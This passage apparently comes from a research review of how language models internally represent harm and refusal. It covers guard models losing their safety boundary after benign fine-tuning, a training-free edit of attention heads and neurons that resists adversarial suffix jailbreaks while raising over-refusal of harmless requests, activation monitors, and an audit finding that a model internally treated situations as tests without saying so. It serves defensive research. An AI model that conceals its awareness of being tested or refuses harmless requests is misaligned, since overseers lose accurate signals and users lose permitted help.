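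Together, the two results suggest that refusal changes while harm judgment does not, but they come from different models and measurements, and *RefusalGuard* tracked only refusal. Zhao and colleagues also write in one of their summaries that fine-tuning had little effect on the internal signal for refusal. If so, a model can stop refusing without much change in its internal signal for either harm or refusal, and the fine-tuning must act on some later step. Measuring both signals in the same model, before and after the same training, would resolve this.

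Representations of harm can also break down. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* trained three dedicated guard models on entirely harmless data, as a company might when adapting them to its field. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful inputs to refusing none, and all its outputs became ambiguous. The study attributes this to the loss of the internal boundary between harmful and harmless inputs. A chat model may retain its harm information more easily because it also uses that information for other tasks, but a developer can't assume that an old monitor will still work on a retrained model. Safety training raises the same concern. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training against attacks rearranges the directions that control refusal.

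Other activation monitors are useful but don't provide evidence about separation. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harm detector from a model's internal states. It handled unfamiliar benchmarks better than guard models that write out a verdict, ran more efficiently, and could check an answer while the model was still writing it. Such a detector only needs the activations to contain information about harm, which they would whether or not the model used a separate signal for refusal.

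### Strengthening the path from detection to refusal

Chu and colleagues built a defence from the detection heads and refusal heads they had identified, along with *safety neurons*, the MLP neurons that write most strongly along the refusal direction. They doubled the output weights of the top 3% of both kinds of head and, in some models, multiplied those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. This requires no training, and the edited model needs no extra computation to run.

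They then generated new adversarial suffixes against each edited model, which is a harder test than reusing suffixes made for the original model. They also measured refusals on 1,000 harmless requests that sound borderline.

| Model | Safe answers under attack | Refusal of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama 2 | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
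| Guanaco | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3 | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

The paper reports an average safety gain of 26.5 percentage points and an average accuracy loss of 1.7 points on four standard benchmarks. (Averaging its per-model results gives 27.5 and 2.0.) The losses are uneven. Qwen2.5 lost nearly eight points on a test of physical reasoning, and Llama 2 became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

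After the edit, over-refusal rose in five of the six models, by between 6 and 17 points (last column). Only Llama 2 improved on both measures. These results don't support Chu and colleagues' suggestion that the edit sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the path seems to increase refusals of harmless requests along with harmful ones, as expected from the argument about tied signals.

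These gains are poor evidence that the path works as Chu and colleagues describe. Llama 3 had the weakest link between detection heads and refusal heads in their patching experiment, yet doubling only the detection heads raised its rate of safe answers under suffix attacks from 72% to 97%.

Combining the edits also had effects that a simple chain wouldn't predict. Under a stronger attack that trains a model to write jailbreaks, these were the rates of safe answers in two of the models:

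| Components strengthened | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 8% |
| Detection heads | 37% | 50% |
| Refusal heads | 54% | 15% |
| Both kinds of head | 89% | 19% |
| Both kinds of head and safety neurons | 27% | 29% |

In Llama 3, strengthening the detection and refusal heads together worked better than strengthening either alone, but strengthening the neurons as well removed most of the benefit. It also lowered the refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 100% to 91%. In Qwen3, strengthening the detection heads alone worked better than any combination. If these heads only passed a harm signal to the refusal heads, strengthening both should have worked at least as well as strengthening one. The larger edits may disrupt other computations that the model needs in order to refuse.

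### Monitors in deployed systems

Some companies already use information from inside their models. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this work because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text is likely to miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic is basing production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

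*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translation method. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, but such checks would be harder to run on every conversation in a live system.

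This work mainly concerns a model's own unwanted behaviour, such as concealing a forbidden action, so its use in production is weak evidence of whether harm judgment survives a jailbreak. But like Latent Guard, it relies on the idea that activations can contain safety-relevant information that the model's answer leaves out.

Anthropic also uses classifiers to block requests related to biological weapons. Attackers can target monitors and classifiers, whether these read text or activations. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company pays outside participants to find jailbreaks and has built an automated system to search for them. It compared the two in bug bounties from April to September 2026, and in October it declared that it had met its goal of having an internal method at least as effective as all the participants combined.
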